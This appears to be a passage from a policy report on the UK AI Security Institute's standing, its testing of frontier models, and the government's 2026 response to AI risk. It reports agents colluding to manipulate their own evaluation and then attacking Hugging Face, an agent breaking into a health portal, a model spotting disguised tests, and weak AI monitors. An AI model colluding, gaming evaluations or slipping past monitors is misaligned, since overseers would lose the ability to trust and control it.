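The June advertisement described an equal partnership between a director, who would lead on policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer, who would lead on science. AISI's website now calls de Zoete and Burnikell its directors. Both know Whitehall well, but neither built his career as an AI researcher. Leung is part-time, and Irving and Gal no longer hold their former posts, so AISI needs a senior scientist who can argue with the directors as an equal. People who are good at judging what ministers will accept may be less able to tell whether a test is sound.

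### What happened to earlier units

The Government Digital Service (GDS) shows how such a unit can survive but lose influence. The government created it in 2011 to improve online public services. Ball attributes its early success to the backing of the Cabinet Office, which let GDS overrule reluctant departments. Francis Maude, the minister behind it, left the Cabinet Office in 2015, and its first head, Mike Bracken, resigned within months. GDS kept running services but found it harder to make departments cooperate.

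In 2024 Labour moved GDS and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence to DSIT, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. The move caused what Dunlop called "teething problems" with hiring senior staff and with the amount of reorganisation involved. Two years later Burnham moved both again, to a culture department that Ball says has traditionally been "a minnow".

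The Vaccine Taskforce had a shorter life. Kate Bingham took charge in May 2020, reported directly to Boris Johnson and left at the end of the year, after the first patients had been vaccinated. In 2022 the government divided the taskforce's remaining work between the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. Closing an emergency unit after the emergency was reasonable, but it broke up the team that had learned to buy vaccines quickly.

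AISI has survived the loss of its political founder, which is encouraging. GDS's experience suggests that AISI's place in the Cabinet Office will help only while the Prime Minister or another senior minister uses it. Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce's job, AISI's has no natural end, so closing AISI would be harder to justify.

### Would an Act of Parliament help AISI?

ARIA has legal protection against ministers who want to close it because Parliament created it by statute, but AISI has no such protection. Kyle (2025) changed AISI's name and emphasis in a speech, and wrote to Onwurah ten days later to explain the change. Burnham moved it to another department without a new law. Ministers could also cut its budget or close it.

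Ministers could move the Sovereign AI Fund just as easily, but it would be harder to wind up. Even if they stopped new investments tomorrow, the state would still own shares in at least eight companies, and someone would have to manage or sell them.

A statute could give AISI a guaranteed life of ten years, like ARIA's, and a duty to publish its findings unless they would help an attacker. It could also let AISI set its own pay and offer permanent jobs without needing civil service exemptions. The duty to publish may be the most valuable part, because AISI's staff are civil servants who answer to ministers who also want investment from the companies AISI tests.

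The main drawback of legislation is delay. ARIA's research powers came into force just over three years after the government promised to create the agency. At Tarassenko's rate for new frontier models, that is about nine generations. Ministers and Parliament would also have to define AISI's job in advance, and its priorities have already changed twice. A law passed in 2023 might have tied it to subjects that matter less now. Full separation from government could also make it harder for AISI to see secret intelligence and speak directly to the Prime Minister.

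Legal protection also has limits. ARIA's Act did not prevent the trouble over Clifford, and ministers can still reduce ARIA's grant. If Parliament legislates for AISI, a short law that protects its existence and its right to publish, but does not fix what it studies, would probably help AISI more than it would slow it down. Ministers could deal with recruitment without waiting for a law, by offering AISI's best temporary staff a quick route to permanent jobs and reporting each year how many specialists leave and where they go.

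## Whether public expertise changes what companies and ministers do

AISI could test every important model and still achieve little if nobody acted on the results. It cannot order a company to fix a model or delay a launch, and ministers are free to ignore its advice.

### What companies have fixed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it works with top AI companies to make their models safer, and the companies' accounts support this. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its protections against biological misuse. The testing covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Some of the reports led OpenAI to change the product, retrain its filters or enforce its rules differently. Anthropic said the same month that it had made a larger change, rebuilding part of its safeguards after British and American government testers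 found a weakness that it could not fix by blocking one attack.

Both companies benefit from being seen to cooperate, and neither account shows what would have happened without AISI. Developers employ people to attack their models, hire private testers and pay outsiders who report flaws. Some of them would probably have found the same weaknesses later. AISI makes the clearest difference when it finds a flaw that the company's own testers missed, because the next person to find it might be an attacker.

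It is harder to credit AISI with the general improvement in safeguards, such as the much longer time experts needed to defeat newer protections against biological misuse. Companies had already promised stronger protections for their most capable models, and a public failure would have hurt their business.

AISI has had less visible influence on whether companies release a model. Anthropic decided to hold back Claude Mythos before AISI published its evaluation, and OpenAI released both Astra models despite its own "Critical" rating. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a launch because of AISI, though one may have done so quietly. AISI could publish how many weaknesses it reports each year, how many the companies fix and how long the fixes take, without describing the weaknesses themselves.

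### The measures of 12 October 2026

Ministers already give figures like these for the government's own computers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that the time taken to fix known weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). That leaves attackers about a sixth of the time to exploit a weakness they learn of. Narayan partly credited a central monitoring service, so the improvement did not come from AI alone.

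The main promise in the speech was to use frontier models more widely in government cyber defence. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That total is hard to judge without knowing how serious the weaknesses were or how many remain. Still, using the models more widely is the measure the government controls most fully, because ministers can repair their own systems without anyone's permission.

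Narayan also wanted to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office said ministers would consider adding ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, and protections against AI systems that escape human oversight. It left the details to talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of these services.

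A reporting duty works only if someone notices the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that organisations often report break-ins by AI agents months after they happen. Her example was an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal. She wants organisations to monitor their agents in real time, and thinks much will depend on how the law defines an incident.

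The third part of the plan was to prepare for such agents. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the culture department would work out how to contain an incident that could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

AISI's experts helped ministers, who had also heard about these risks from others, to understand them. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

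On 4 September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after that incident. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told another Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That committee began an inquiry the day after his October speech, with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It planned to compare the proposed additions to the Bill with the evidence it heard (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

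### The letter of 29 November 2026

Seven weeks later, on 29 November, AISI made its most direct attempt to influence a Prime Minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

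The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains the concern. Better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. If this continued with no human involvement, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. AISI does not know how far the process will go, and says progress could slow down or speed up.

If a company now releases a model every six months, and each model helps it build the next in 25% less time, the next three gaps would be about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months. By the third, testers would have less than half the time they have today. But the gaps might hardly shrink if experiments have to wait for scarce computer chips.

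ai-monitor lists some of the evidence in the letter:

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| Each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI work per working day, up from half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI |
| AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using a company's internal data |
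| GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them | AISI |

The amount of AI work has grown much faster than the pace of progress. OpenAI's figure for AI work rose almost twelvefold in a year, while METR found that the rate of improvement at Anthropic only about doubled. The two figures cover different companies and measure different things, but they suggest that a day of an agent's work adds much less than a day of a researcher's.

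Even the doubling is not all due to AI. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explains that the doubling is for well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the increase.

The letter's figures on oversight are at least as worrying. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of them. Using AI to check AI has its own problems. As a monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's known violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning made bad behaviour look sensible.

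AISI can test finished models itself, but it relies heavily on what companies choose to reveal about how fast their internal research is moving. The letter's main warning is about this.

### What Burnham did with the letter

Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, on 30 November. He included AISI's statements of uncertainty but added a firmer view of his own, that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed this view to AISI, which had called the prospect "highly uncertain". The transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that Burnham said it after he had finished quoting the passage from the letter.

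His warning had more force because a cyber-attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, the Friday before. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI. Staff followed a rehearsed plan and took services offline. Payments continued, but people could not make new claims or update existing ones online. Investigators had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data.

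Burnham added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks.

The letter was only one reason for Burnham's change of tone. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before it arrived, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he told MPs that people in the laboratories were worried too and thought governments needed to intervene. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, noted that it had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. AISI probably had more effect on when Burnham spoke, and how confidently, than on what he proposed.

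*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, in addition to the existing AI Taskforce. Burnham also ordered an investigation into the DWP attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

### The plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham's larger aim is an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, from the United States and will host its leaders in Manchester in November 2027. He wants them to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four principles:

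- People can control AI, see when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The plan predates the letter: *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was already presenting Britain as an honest broker. AISI gives him something to offer the other members. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

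The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. According to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the obstacles include American doubts, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. The headline describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing", and a smaller group would agree more easily. But an agreement without the United States and China would leave out the governments with the most power over frontier developers.

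Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until the summit. AISI estimates, with its smaller test budget, that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in the year before the leaders meet. Yet the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Slow negotiations would also delay action at home.

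AISI may have more influence through Washington than through the G20. The Star reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that resembled the British approach. Because of Washington's power over the companies, a good British test that American officials adopt could achieve more than a British law.

### Which measures have money, a date or a law

The October Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If this includes the £120 million promised to AISI, the institute's share is about a quarter.

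| Measure | Money | Date | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI in government cyber defence | Probably part of the £500 million | Under way | No new law needed |
| Response to incidents with AI agents | £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit | None announced | None announced |
| Reports of serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours | – | After the Bill becomes law | In the Bill |
| Reports of AI incidents and near misses | None announced | None announced | Possible addition to the Bill or related rules |
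| Cyber rules for government services | None announced | None announced | Planned amendment promises only a review |
| National Cyber Action Plan | – | 9 December 2026 | – |
| AISI's proposed international standards | – | Before the Miami meeting | None |
| Manchester Compact | – | November 2027 | None |

Cyber defence has the strongest support, and the measures closest to the dangers in AISI's letter have the weakest, because the Bill mainly covers organisations that attackers might target and the new unit will respond to AI systems that are already out of control. The only amendment the Prime Minister's Office promised on 30 November was for a review of whether the Bill's rules should cover government services, which is a modest step after an attack on the department that pays benefits. The office did not promise the clause on inspecting AI companies that was proposed in October.

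### A credible warning with few tools behind it

AISI gave Burnham a source that listeners could not easily dismiss. In September, after Anthropic researchers warned of catastrophe, the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him describing a debate that ranged from "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype". A company that says its product is dangerously powerful may also be advertising it, but AISI has nothing to sell. The Danish newspaper article *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) reports that AISI's letter drew attention around the world, and notes that Britain had until then been more relaxed about AI than the rest of Europe.

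Burnham could quote civil servants who had tested the models themselves and admitted what they did not know. That is a gain in state capacity, even if he would have said something similar without them.

The commentary that followed was mostly about what Burnham could do next. The Institute for Government's podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, with Alex Hern of The Economist, discussed how the Prime Minister "or anyone else" could prepare for the next AI shock. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, warned that Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. Barker also reported that Narayan had advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack, which is sensible but leaves citizens to prepare for a failure that the government cannot rule out.

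Anthropic's dealings with Parliament show how little Britain can demand. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Byrne's committee wrote to Anthropic about this on 27 November. On 4 December White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused to provide either the full report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Yet Amodei had called that week for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which no government could enforce without such information.

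Publishing the details could speed up the race that worries AISI, so Anthropic has a serious reason to keep them from the public. That reason does not apply to AISI, which already handles secret material. Ministers could use the Bill to require large developers to tell AISI in confidence how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their unreleased models are improving and how many of their monitors' warnings a person reads. American companies might resist, and the US government might support them. But the duty would be narrower than compulsory testing before release, and it would cover the months when, according to AISI, companies use their strongest models to build the next ones.
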